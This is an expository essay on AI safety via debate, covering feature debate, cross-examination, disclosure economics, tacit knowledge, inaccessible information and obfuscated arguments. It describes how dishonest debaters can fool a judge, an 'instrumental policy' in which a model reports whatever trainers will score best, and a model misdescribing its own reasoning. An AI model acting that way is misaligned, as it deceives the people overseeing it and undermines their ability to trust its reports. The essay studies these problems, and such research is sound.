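Kovařík and Carey study a simplified game called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and every argument reveals the value of one feature. The judge can verify any one feature per debate, which is enough to deter false reports, so the model leaves them out. After each debater has made N arguments, the judge averages the answer over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to this average wins. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so the average is the judge's probability of "yes".

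This example has three features, each independently true with probability ½. The third is permanently unobservable. The debaters know its value, but no argument can reveal it and no experiment can test it. Each debater has enough turns to reveal the other two. The table gives the judge's final probability of "yes" for two questions.

| The two visible features | Are all three true? | Is the number of true features odd? |
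|---|---|---|
| Both true | ½ | ½ |
| One true, one false | 0 | ½ |
| Both false | 0 | ½ |

For the first question, one visible false feature decides the answer, regardless of the third feature, and the debater who gains from a low answer will reveal it. If both visible features are true, the other debater will reveal them, and the judge's final estimate is ½, the prior probability that the third feature is true. The debaters' best answer is then "½", even if they know that the third feature is true.

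Without a debate, the judge would answer 1/8, with an average error of 7/32, or about 0.22. The debate reduces the average error to 1/8. But if the judge had to say yes or no, the debate would only show which cases are guesses, without improving accuracy. Always saying "no" is right in seven of the eight worlds. After the debate, the judge is certain and correct in six worlds and has to guess in the other two, which also averages seven correct answers.

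For the second question, the two visible features don't help the judge. If the debaters reveal that both are true, the total is odd only if the third is true as well, and if they reveal that only one is true, the total is odd only if the third is false. Either way, the judge still puts the probability of an odd total at ½. The visible features would help if the third were more predictable. For example, if it were true 90% of the time, the judge would end at 90% or 10% after seeing the other two.

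Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This test does not detect the hidden feature. In the odd-number debate, the judge ends at ½ whoever speaks last, so the order makes no difference, but the answer is still as far from the truth as it can be without favouring either side.

Hidden facts may also leave clues that the judge can check. Suppose the judge cannot see the recording of the coin but can establish that a gambler who had bet on heads bought drinks for everyone afterwards. This is six times as likely if the coin landed heads. The gambler's brother, who had made the same bet, went home angry, which is twice as likely if it landed tails. If the two clues are independent given the result, the odds on heads are 6 to 2, a probability of 75%.

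Kovařík and Carey analyse debates of this kind, in which each debater reveals the strongest clues for its side and the judge adds up their weights. They define the true answer as the probability supported by all the visible clues together, so an answer of 75% for heads has no error even if both debaters watched the coin land tails. A debate can therefore be truth-promoting about the clues and still leave the judge wrong about the coin in a quarter of such cases.

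### Too few rounds and no access

Whether feature debate is truth-promoting can depend on the number of rounds. Proposition 9 in Kovařík and Carey's paper states that it is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more than N features, where N is the number of arguments each debater can make, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant without the other's help.

Proposition 10 concerns questions that depend on N + 1 features, one more than either debater can reveal. The error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and ½ on average. The worst-case example is the question of whether all N + 1 features are true, with each so unlikely that the judge is sure of "no" until the last has been revealed. The honest debater can reveal N of them, but the opponent spends its own turns on irrelevant features, so the last is never revealed. The average-case example is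 the question of whether the number of true features is odd. The judge stays at ½ until all N + 1 have been revealed, and either debater can keep the judge there by revealing none of them.

Adding one round solves both problems because Proposition 9 then applies, but if even one relevant feature is permanently unobservable, the proposition doesn't apply for any number of rounds.

A shrewder judge could also fix some short debates. Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who considered this could infer that if a debater arguing that the features are not all true doesn't reveal a false one, there probably isn't one, because revealing it would have won the debate. This inference doesn't work for a hidden feature, because a debater who cannot reveal it will be silent about it whether it is true or false.

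The same distinction applies to the number of human judgements a debate needs. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on this number for protocols that treat human judgement as an oracle. Suppose a claim breaks down into smaller claims over d levels, and let ρ be roughly the number of separate groups of answers at one level that could each overturn the conclusion above. A reasonable chance of finding the flaw then takes on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> judgements or more, which is about 81 if ρ is 3 and there are four levels. That may be expensive, but a project with enough judges could do it. No number of judgements would settle the coin debate, because each one would be the same whichever way the coin landed.

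### How one pixel can be enough

Irving and colleagues designed a game in which the judge sees almost nothing and can still learn the truth. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it is. The judge does not see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel during the debate, and neither can fake the pixel. One pixel hardly ever distinguishes a cat from a dog, so this may seem little better than flipping a coin.

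By contrast, the judge could check any claim about a pixel. Suppose the honest debater, arguing that the image shows a cat, says that a certain pixel is green. If the claim were false, the opponent could reveal the pixel and win. If the opponent does not, the judge can take the claim as true. A debater can therefore establish the colours of many pixels without revealing any of them.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, the honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The opponent replies that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater points out that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green. The opponent needs another lie to explain this, and each new lie concerns a smaller part of the picture. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest debater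 reveals that pixel. Irving and colleagues did not run a formal experiment, but when they played the game, they found it extremely difficult to lie, provided the players knew how to play.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, any picture of a cat differs from any picture of a dog in at least one pixel, so some experiment can tell the two worlds apart. The judge doesn't know which experiment that is but learns it through the debate. In the coin debate, no experiment can tell the two worlds apart.

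The method depends on commitments, which are claims a debater cannot take back. Kovařík and Carey list three ways a debater can lose: contradicting its answer, contradicting its earlier claims, or making a claim specific enough for the judge to check and find false. A dishonest debater that is free to change its story can avoid all three for much longer.

Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to measure the effect of one kind of commitment. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. In one version, the dishonest program won if the judge chose any wrong digit. In the other, it had to name its false digit at the start.

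| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side's wins, no commitment | Honest side's wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference, though the scoring explains part of it. With commitment, the judge only had to choose between two digits instead of ten.

None of this affects a debater who says only "tails", because it contradicts neither its answer nor any earlier claim, and the judge has nothing to check.

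### Questioning separate copies

A dishonest debater may still give itself away if it is questioned further. Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues introduced to deal with ambiguous claims, uses this idea by letting a debater question separate copies of its opponent. Each copy dates from when the opponent made a particular claim, and the copies cannot communicate. Under the rules they tried, a debater could ask its question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

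In one physics debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" might mean the underwater volume of the ice alone, or of the ice and the air together. The debater can switch meanings when challenged, as with the primes "between 5 and 10".

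Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater choose between two meanings. If its saved copy answers that it meant the ice alone, the honest debater can reply that more ice under water does not imply a greater total displacement. If the copy answers that it meant the ice and air together, the honest debater can reply that the air has escaped rather than sunk lower. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

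This might catch a lie about the hidden coin if the liar is careless. Suppose the recording also shows a chipped table, a spilled drink and a man in a blue hat. A debater who invents a different scene has to invent every detail, and separate copies may invent different ones. Copies of the honest debater will agree, because they all remember the same recording. The judge could then spot the liar without seeing the recording, much as a detective compares the stories of suspects questioned in separate rooms.

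A capable liar can describe the recording truthfully except for the face of the coin. All its copies can follow the same rule, so they will agree about the table, the drink and the hat, and they will all say "tails". If the result affected other things, such as who picked up the money, the liar has to change its account of those too, but it can work out what would have happened and keep to that version. Cross-examination then helps only if the judge can check one of the altered details.

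The judge's instructions do not help either. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a judge can accept any claim on which both agree. But when one says "heads" and the other says "tails", the judge can infer that one of them is lying but not which one.

Barnes and colleagues also have doubts about cross-examination where it does apply. A dishonest debater might answer so evasively that nothing it says is specific enough to use against it. They think the game may also have no equilibrium, because each debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, even though all of them are copies of the same system. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if their moves differ but cannot secretly agree on a move. Without an equilibrium, there may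 be no stable behaviour for training to reach.

### What economists know about interested advisers

Economists studied similar problems long before AI debate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the basic model of talk that the listener cannot check. A sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender divides the possible observations into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in.

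Suppose an adviser knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to the number, the adviser wants an action 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want. If the listener believed exact reports, the adviser would add 0.1, so exact reports cannot be credible. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener then chooses 0.65 for "high" and 0.15 for "low". At exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the adviser wanted an action higher by 0.25 or more, the listener would learn nothing.

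The adviser can convey some information because it wants a higher action when the number is higher. A debater that has answered "heads", however, wants the judge to believe "heads" however the coin landed. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study senders like this debater, who want only to push the listener's belief up or down. They note that unverifiable talk cannot influence the listener in equilibrium. If one message raised the listener's belief more than another, a sender who wanted a higher belief would always send it, so the message would carry no information.

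The result is very different when the parties can prove what they say. Suppose a used car has a grade from 1 to 5, and the seller can either prove the grade or stay silent. A seller with a grade 5 car will prove it. Buyers then expect a silent seller's car to be 2.5 on average, so sellers with grades 3 and 4 will prove theirs too. Silence now suggests grade 1 or 2, which gives a seller with a grade 2 car a reason to prove it. In the end, buyers conclude that a silent seller's car is grade 1. Economists call this unravelling, and it works with a single seller.

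It does require a buyer who can follow the reasoning and knows what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is neither. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, all the information comes out if, in each state of the world, some sender wants that state to be known. Two debaters with opposite answers about the coin meet this condition because one of them always gains from the truth, and that debater would play the recording to the judge if they could.

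*Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) shows that full revelation is possible even when the parties can prove very little. It considers trials, political debates and other settings in which the parties care about the decision but not about the facts themselves. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies decision-makers who know little about the speakers except that their preferences conflict, and again finds that surprisingly little provability is needed.

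A little evidence can be enough to settle a debate. Suppose a prize is in one of a thousand boxes. The debaters cannot open the box with the prize, but each may open one empty box. The honest debater names the right box, and its opponent names another. The honest debater then opens the opponent's box and shows that it is empty. Opening a random empty box would have given the judge almost no information, but opening this one proves the opponent wrong because the opponent had committed to it. If the debaters could not open any boxes, the judge would have no way to tell who was right, as in the coin debate.

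### When silence stops being evidence

The buyers could draw a conclusion from a seller's silence because they knew that every seller could have proved the car's grade. Similarly, the judge can treat a debater's refusal to reveal a disputed pixel as an admission of the opponent's claim only if the judge knows that the debater could have revealed the pixel. If the debater may have had no evidence to show, the judge can't tell whether its silence is an admission.

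Kartik and colleagues use a model of this problem that goes back to the economist Ronald Dye's work in 1985. A sender has evidence with probability p. The sender may show it or pretend to have none, but cannot fake it, and a sender who really has none cannot prove that. Suppose that the evidence, if it exists, proves how a fair coin landed, and that the sender wants the judge to believe "heads". The sender will show evidence of heads and conceal evidence of tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after silence is

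½(1 − p) / [½(1 − p) + ½] = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

The numerator is the probability that the coin landed heads and the sender had no evidence. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the coin landed tails, in which case the sender is silent with or without evidence.

| Chance that the sender has evidence | Probability of heads after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
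| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

The judge can treat a debater's silence as a confession in the first row but learns nothing from it in the last. The hidden coin belongs in the last row, even though both debaters saw how it landed, because p is the chance of having evidence that the judge can examine.

When there are two debaters, their silences can cancel out. Suppose one side argues for heads and the other for tails, and each independently has evidence with probability p. The first side's silence multiplies the odds on heads by 1 − p, and the second side's silence divides them by the same amount. If both are silent, the judge is back at 50%, even when p is 90%. If the judge knows one side was more likely to have evidence, that side's silence is stronger evidence against it, a point the economist Hyun Song Shin used in his work on the burden of proof.

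Rivalry can be even less useful when disclosure is costly. Kartik and colleagues show that each sender then discloses less if the other discloses more, so adding a second sender can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the two want opposite things. A debate with a tight word limit may have this problem, because a debater that describes one piece of evidence has less space for other arguments.

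When concealing evidence carries a penalty, each sender discloses more if the other does. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the American road safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A debate could also penalise concealment, but only if somebody eventually found the evidence the debater had kept back.

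## Knowledge that the knower cannot explain

A debater that watched a coin land can at least describe what it saw, but someone who knows a thing by its look or feel may have nothing to describe. If so, they can only repeat their answer when the judge asks for reasons, and a bluffer can do that just as well.

### Knowing more than you can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists know how to stay upright but usually can't say how they do it, and may even hold a mistaken theory about it. In Polanyi's account, people attend to a whole, such as a friend's face, while relying on details they do not attend to, such as the shape of the eyes. Their knowledge of the details is tacit to the extent that they cannot say what the details are.

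Almost any description of a friend would fit millions of other people, yet you could tell the friend from all of them at a glance. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi thought the lists were useless until the students had learned to apply them at the bedside. He also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which ones these were.

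Tacit knowledge can be made partly explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which may help in training. Polanyi thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner must still discover the knack of combining the movements.

### The chicken sexers

Philosophers often illustrate tacit knowledge with the people who sort day-old chicks by sex for egg producers. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) explains that the case appeals to them because it looks like knowledge without a justification. Experts sort about a thousand chicks an hour and say that they often have no idea how they decide. Horsey quotes one as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

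Chick sexing is less mysterious than it seems. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Carlson marked a set of pictures to show where he looked, circling a bump about the size of a pinhead. The psychologists noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

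They then wrote a page of instructions that took novices about a minute to read. The novices' accuracy on 18 pictures rose from 60.5% to 84%, while a group without instructions went from 59% to 54% on its second attempt. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. After the instructions, the novices also tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals.

A minute's reading did not make the novices as good as professionals. The pictures included many rare and difficult types and lacked information that professionals get by handling a live chick. On live chicks, the professionals reported reaching an accuracy of about 99%, though they took an average of 2.4 months to reach even 95%. But the experiment shows that people can rely on a simple feature they cannot describe, and that someone else may be able to identify and describe it. So a debater's failure to give a reason is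 only weak evidence that no reason exists.

Horsey argues that even recognition that feels instantaneous relies on separate cues. He cites reading experiments in which people often accepted "rows" as the name of a flower, apparently because they had converted the letters into sounds without noticing. If Horsey is right, every skill of this kind has parts that somebody could in principle identify, though there may be too many to explain to a judge.

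### Reliability or reasons

Whether a chicken sexer's unexplained judgement is justified depends on what justification requires. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He noted that people trust perception, memory and good reasoning, which usually lead to the truth, and distrust wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error. Reliability comes in degrees, so your belief that you saw a mountain goat is better justified after a good look from 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away.

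Even good reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore requires reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning that true premises usually lead to true conclusions, and requires the premises themselves to be justified.

Goldman's theory does not require people to be able to defend a belief for it to be justified. For example, someone who learned a fact from compelling evidence may remember the fact but forget the evidence. Goldman holds that their belief is still justified, even though they could not say why. Philosophers call this an externalist theory because what justifies a belief may be something the believer is not aware of.

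Laurence BonJour challenged such theories in 1980 with the case of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant under certain conditions. Norman has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general, or his own. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other reason to believe it. Under Goldman's basic principle, the belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour disagreed because, from Norman's point of view, the belief is true only by accident. The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes a later passage in which BonJour calls having a reason "an essentially internalist notion", meaning that the reason must be available to the person who has it.

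The dispute is still open. Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* argues that BonJour's arguments do not seriously challenge externalism because they rest on a questionable idea of responsible belief. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) takes the case more seriously. It argues that several reliabilist replies fail, and looks for an answer in higher-order defeat, in which someone has grounds to distrust how they formed a belief.

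Chicken sexers are in a much better position than Norman because they find out how often they are right. Biederman and Shiffrar report that in the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97% accurate would have lost money. A sexer who earned a living this way had good reason to trust a judgement made at a glance, even without knowing what it was based on. BonJour could therefore accept the sexer's judgement and still reject Norman's.

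Debate is designed so that the judge applies BonJour's standard. The judge rewards debaters for the support they can show, and a debater in Norman's position has none. If it says "New York" and its opponent says "Chicago", each can claim to have a reliable intuition.

Accepting Goldman's theory would not help the judge. The honest debater's belief might be justified without a supporting reason, but the judge would still need a reliable way to choose whom to believe. Believing whichever debater claims an intuition doesn't work when both do, and choosing at random is right only half the time, so the judge needs a reason to believe one debater over the other.

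The debater could offer its own reliability as a reason, but Goldman acknowledges that the same judgement belongs to many types of process, broad and narrow, which may differ in reliability. A model might be right about 95% of all medical scans but only 60% of scans of very young children. For a scan of a baby, one debater would cite the 95% figure, its opponent would cite the 60% figure, and the judge would have to decide which one applied.

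### Answers that come without their reasons

AI systems acquire much of their knowledge by generalising from data, but debate is better suited to checking step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many answers that they could not defend to a layperson in a reasonable time. An argument that is short when it uses an expert's concepts may be very long without them. The expert may also trust those concepts because of long experience, not because they follow from anything simpler.

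The discussion below their post includes an example from physics. Someone who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. This feeling could rightly make them suspicious of an opponent's argument, but the judge cannot check the feeling. Tacit knowledge can therefore matter even when the true answer has an ordinary argument, because the honest debater may use it to decide where to look for a flaw.

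An honest debater may also have to give an argument that differs from the way it reached its answer. If it used an instinctive shortcut, it must either justify the shortcut to the judge or set out the whole argument without it.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a simple case of this difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the total while another calculated its last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

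This explanation misdescribed how the model had reached its answer, but it was a sound argument for 95. A debate judge could check it and accept the answer without knowing the model's internal pathways. The mismatch between the explanation and the model's actual process matters more when there is no schoolbook method, as when a model recognises a tumour by its overall look. The model may still give a fluent explanation, but checking it would give the judge little evidence about whether the diagnosis was right.

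A model may also answer a question without writing out any reasoning. It may still be able to construct a valid argument afterwards, so the missing reasoning doesn't mean its knowledge is tacit. But an opponent or judge who wants to know where the answer came from has less to examine.

### What a trainer can get a model to report

Christiano's idea of inaccessible information describes a similar problem from the trainer's side. *Introduction to inaccessible information* summarises it roughly as anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. Christiano defines it through two ways in which information can become accessible:

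- **Checking.** The trainer can test a claim with the help of other accessible information. One test at some point during training is enough.
- **Transfer.** The simplest model that gives some accessible information also gives this information. If a model predicts tomorrow's weather by simulating the physics, for example, the same simulation might also work for next month.

Starting from what the trainer can observe, these two steps can be repeated until they add nothing new. Whatever the model knows beyond that point is inaccessible. Christiano offers pairs of questions as likely examples, including these three:

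| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Has someone broken into my computer? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

Inaccessible information need not be tacit. A model might be able to output the sentence "someone has broken into the computer", but training cannot reliably make it do so when the sentence is true. Christiano expects AI systems to build up important knowledge of this kind, partly because it would give them a competitive advantage.

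The information is hard to extract because a model can get a good score without reporting what it believes. A model that predicts what Alice will say may represent her mood internally, because her mood affects her words, but it needs a further mechanism to turn that representation into an answer to "Is Alice happy?" The model's trainers cannot check that answer, so they reward the model for being right about what they can check and for being plausible and consistent about everything else.

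Two policies could do well under this training. One reports what the model believes. The other, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy, gives whichever answer the model predicts will score best. The trainers can see the scores, so the scores are accessible information, and a model that understands its training well enough can predict them.

Suppose the trainers ask 100 questions and can check 80 of them. The honest and instrumental policies both answer those 80 correctly, because correct answers score best. On the other 20, the instrumental policy gives whatever answer the trainers will find most believable. If the truth always looks believable to them, both policies score 100, and the trainers have little control over which one the model learns. If the truth looks wrong to them on five of those 20, the honest policy scores 95 and training favours the instrumental one.

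A true explanation can easily seem less convincing than a false one. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream today. The true explanation is that Bob refuses it every third day, but people may be more convinced by the explanation that he refuses it on cold days and today is cold.

The instrumental policy may also be simpler to learn. It only has to swap one question for another, whereas the honest policy has to translate the model's internal representations into words. Consistency checks may not help, because a model that can predict the checks can prepare a story that passes them.

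Christiano describes the argument as informal and thinks there may be ways around it. The instrumental policy may take more computation, because it has to compute what is true and then what to say. If honest answers scored just as well, a training process that favoured policies using less computation might select the honest one. Christiano doesn't know how to use this, because favouring simple models also has important benefits.

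The judge's verdict determines a debater's score, so a debater does best by giving the answer that will win. Debate can make that the truthful answer if the opponent can expose a false one. But when the debaters disagree about Alice's mood and neither can give the judge any evidence, having an opponent doesn't change which answer sounds most believable.

### Learning from verdicts alone

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to every argument. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how the debaters could learn this. They suspect that an AI system's advantage over people will come less from computation than from having learned facts about the world that people have not.

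Their model calls the judge a verifier. It is a rule v that takes a yes-or-no question x and a transcript, and returns a verdict. A Proposer states an answer, and then the Proposer and a Responder take turns until each has made n arguments. The true answer to x is defined as the only y for which

∃p₁ ∀r₁ ∃p₂ ∀r₂ … ∃pₙ ∀rₙ: v(x, p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ) = y.

The Proposer can get the verdict y whatever the Responder replies. The debaters know only a set of possible verifiers that includes the actual one. After each debate they see the verdict, but nobody tells them the true answer. They make a mistake whenever the Proposer's answer is false.

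The main theorem concerns debaters who cooperate to learn the truth instead of trying to beat each other. It uses a number called the debate learning dimension, which is defined using trees. Each tree lists everything the debaters could do in each round and gives one possible verdict and next question in response. The count for a path through the tree is the number of mistakes the debaters make under whichever remaining possibility makes them most wrong. A tree's depth is the lowest count among its paths, and the dimension is the greatest depth of any tree. Lechner and colleagues prove that debaters who do not randomise can keep their mistakes within a fixed limit exactly when this dimension is finite, and that the smallest limit they can guarantee is the dimension itself.

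In one of their examples, the same question comes up in every round, and there are 20 possible arguments. If the answer is "no", the verdict is always "no". If it is "yes", exactly one argument produces the verdict "yes", but the debaters don't know which. They can try two arguments per round, so they find out the answer within ten rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" in the meantime, they make five mistakes and then no more.

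Wrong verdicts from the judge can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. If the judge wrongly says "no" the first k times it hears the winning argument, the debaters have to try every argument more than k times. Lechner and colleagues prove that in cases like this the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times the dimension. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a correct answer after most rounds, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

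In another example, the true answer never changes, and the verdict matches it for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds. When each question is new, the verdict is then right with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so it carries no information about the true answer and the debaters can only guess.

Competition can also slow learning. In one case, debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret, where regret is roughly the number of rounds they lose but could have won, give a false answer half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But this result depends on the Proposer continuing to guess after the first verdict has revealed the answer. A Proposer that remembered the verdict would have the same worst-case regret and also make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also prove that competing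 debaters never give more false answers than the sum of their regrets. So if both learn to win nearly every debate they can, nearly all the answers will be true.

These results cover learned knowledge only if it comes with a winning argument, meaning one that could survive every reply, because the model defines the true answer as the one that has such an argument. A system that recognises tumours by their overall look may be right about a scan without having a winning argument. If the false diagnosis had the winning argument instead, it would be true by the model's definition, and debaters who learned perfectly would learn to give it.

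## Arguments too long to check

Even when a true answer has a sound argument, the judge may be unable to tell that argument from an unsound one. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when their team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions.

### A trick that survived every change of rules

The first judges were workers from an online platform, and they judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. These judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the harder problems in the debates would be too difficult for them.

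Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some dragged out the debate by repeatedly returning to the same question, so the new rules deducted part of a debater's score for choosing which point to argue next. Others made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the rules let an opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

A dishonest debater could still use one trick, which was to build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

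A debater can defend a wrong answer without knowing where its own argument fails. It picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true, argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and then defends both parts in the same way. Eventually, it is either defending something true or has assumed so many false claims that it can easily derive the answer from them.

The honest arguments were also long. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. At the final steps, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 96% against nearly 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a step to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

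This evidence is informal. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically.

### A number that is hard to factor

You can sometimes prove that a number has factors without finding any. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, 2<sup>90</sup> would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Refined versions of this test are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors of such numbers can be very hard, and the security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on that difficulty.

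Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Suppose the debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test, answers "yes", and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater answers "no", picks a number X, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

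The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but if it could reliably say which, it could factor RSA-2048.

The smaller of the two primes is below the square root of RSA-2048, which is less than 2<sup>1024</sup>. If the dishonest debater keeps halving this range, the dispute reaches a single number after about 1,024 rounds. An honest debater who guesses every time has about one chance in 2<sup>1024</sup> of ending at the factor, and 2<sup>1024</sup> has 309 digits.

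Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, the opponent's failure to find an error in the proof is evidence that there is none, whereas the honest debater's failure to find a factor is little evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano could find no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

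### One false step in a million

Their example from formal logic shows how a debater can hide a flaw even from itself. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to prove a false statement F. It picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. It then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. To defend these two claims, it uses two more undecided statements, B and C, which gives four steps:

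1. If B, then A.
2. If (if B, then A), then A.
3. If C, then (if A, then F).
4. If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F).

Steps 1 and 2 together prove A, and steps 3 and 4 prove that A implies F. The four steps therefore prove F, but exactly one of them is false:

| Is A true? | Is the other statement true? | False step |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
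| Yes | C is false | 4 |

If the three statements are independent, each row has a probability of ¼. The honest debater knows that one step is false but has no reason to suspect any step more than the others.

The dishonest debater can keep splitting each step S into two parts, "if D, then S" and "if (if D, then S), then S", where D is a new undecided statement. If S is true, both parts are true, and if S is false, exactly one part is false. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false step.

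After 20 levels, the argument has 1,048,576 steps. A judge who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. The dishonest debater's task is much easier because a debate follows only one branch, so they need only 20 undecided statements.

### Why "the flaw is somewhere" is no answer

The honest debater could tell the judge that the argument must contain a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose the judge knows that a million-step argument has either one false step or none, and considers the two equally likely. The judge checks 1,000 steps at random and finds them all correct. A sound argument would always pass this check, but a flawed one would pass 99.9% of the time, so the judge's probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 50.025%.

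The difficulty remains even if debaters state probabilities. Under the team's rules, the honest debater could say that A and "if A, then F" were each 50% likely but could not both be true. That describes what it knows, but a dishonest debater can say the same about two true claims.

The judge could reject the objection if there were good reason to think the objector would have found any real flaw by now. But an honest debater with a sound argument may not know whether the objector would have found one, or may know it only from long experience that the judge does not share. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

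### From PSPACE to MA

The result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes that the honest debater can always find the false branch. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can only compute in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. A question belongs to MA if every true "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a fast randomized checker will probably accept, and the checker will probably reject any supposed proof of a false "yes".

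PSPACE allows arguments far too long to write out, provided the debaters know which branch to follow. If they have to search for the flaw, the argument must be short enough to search. In that case, they could write it all out and have a model trained to imitate the judge check every step.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a similar setup in which both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's during the debate. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but that it does not let debate solve problems outside MA.

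### Writing out the whole argument

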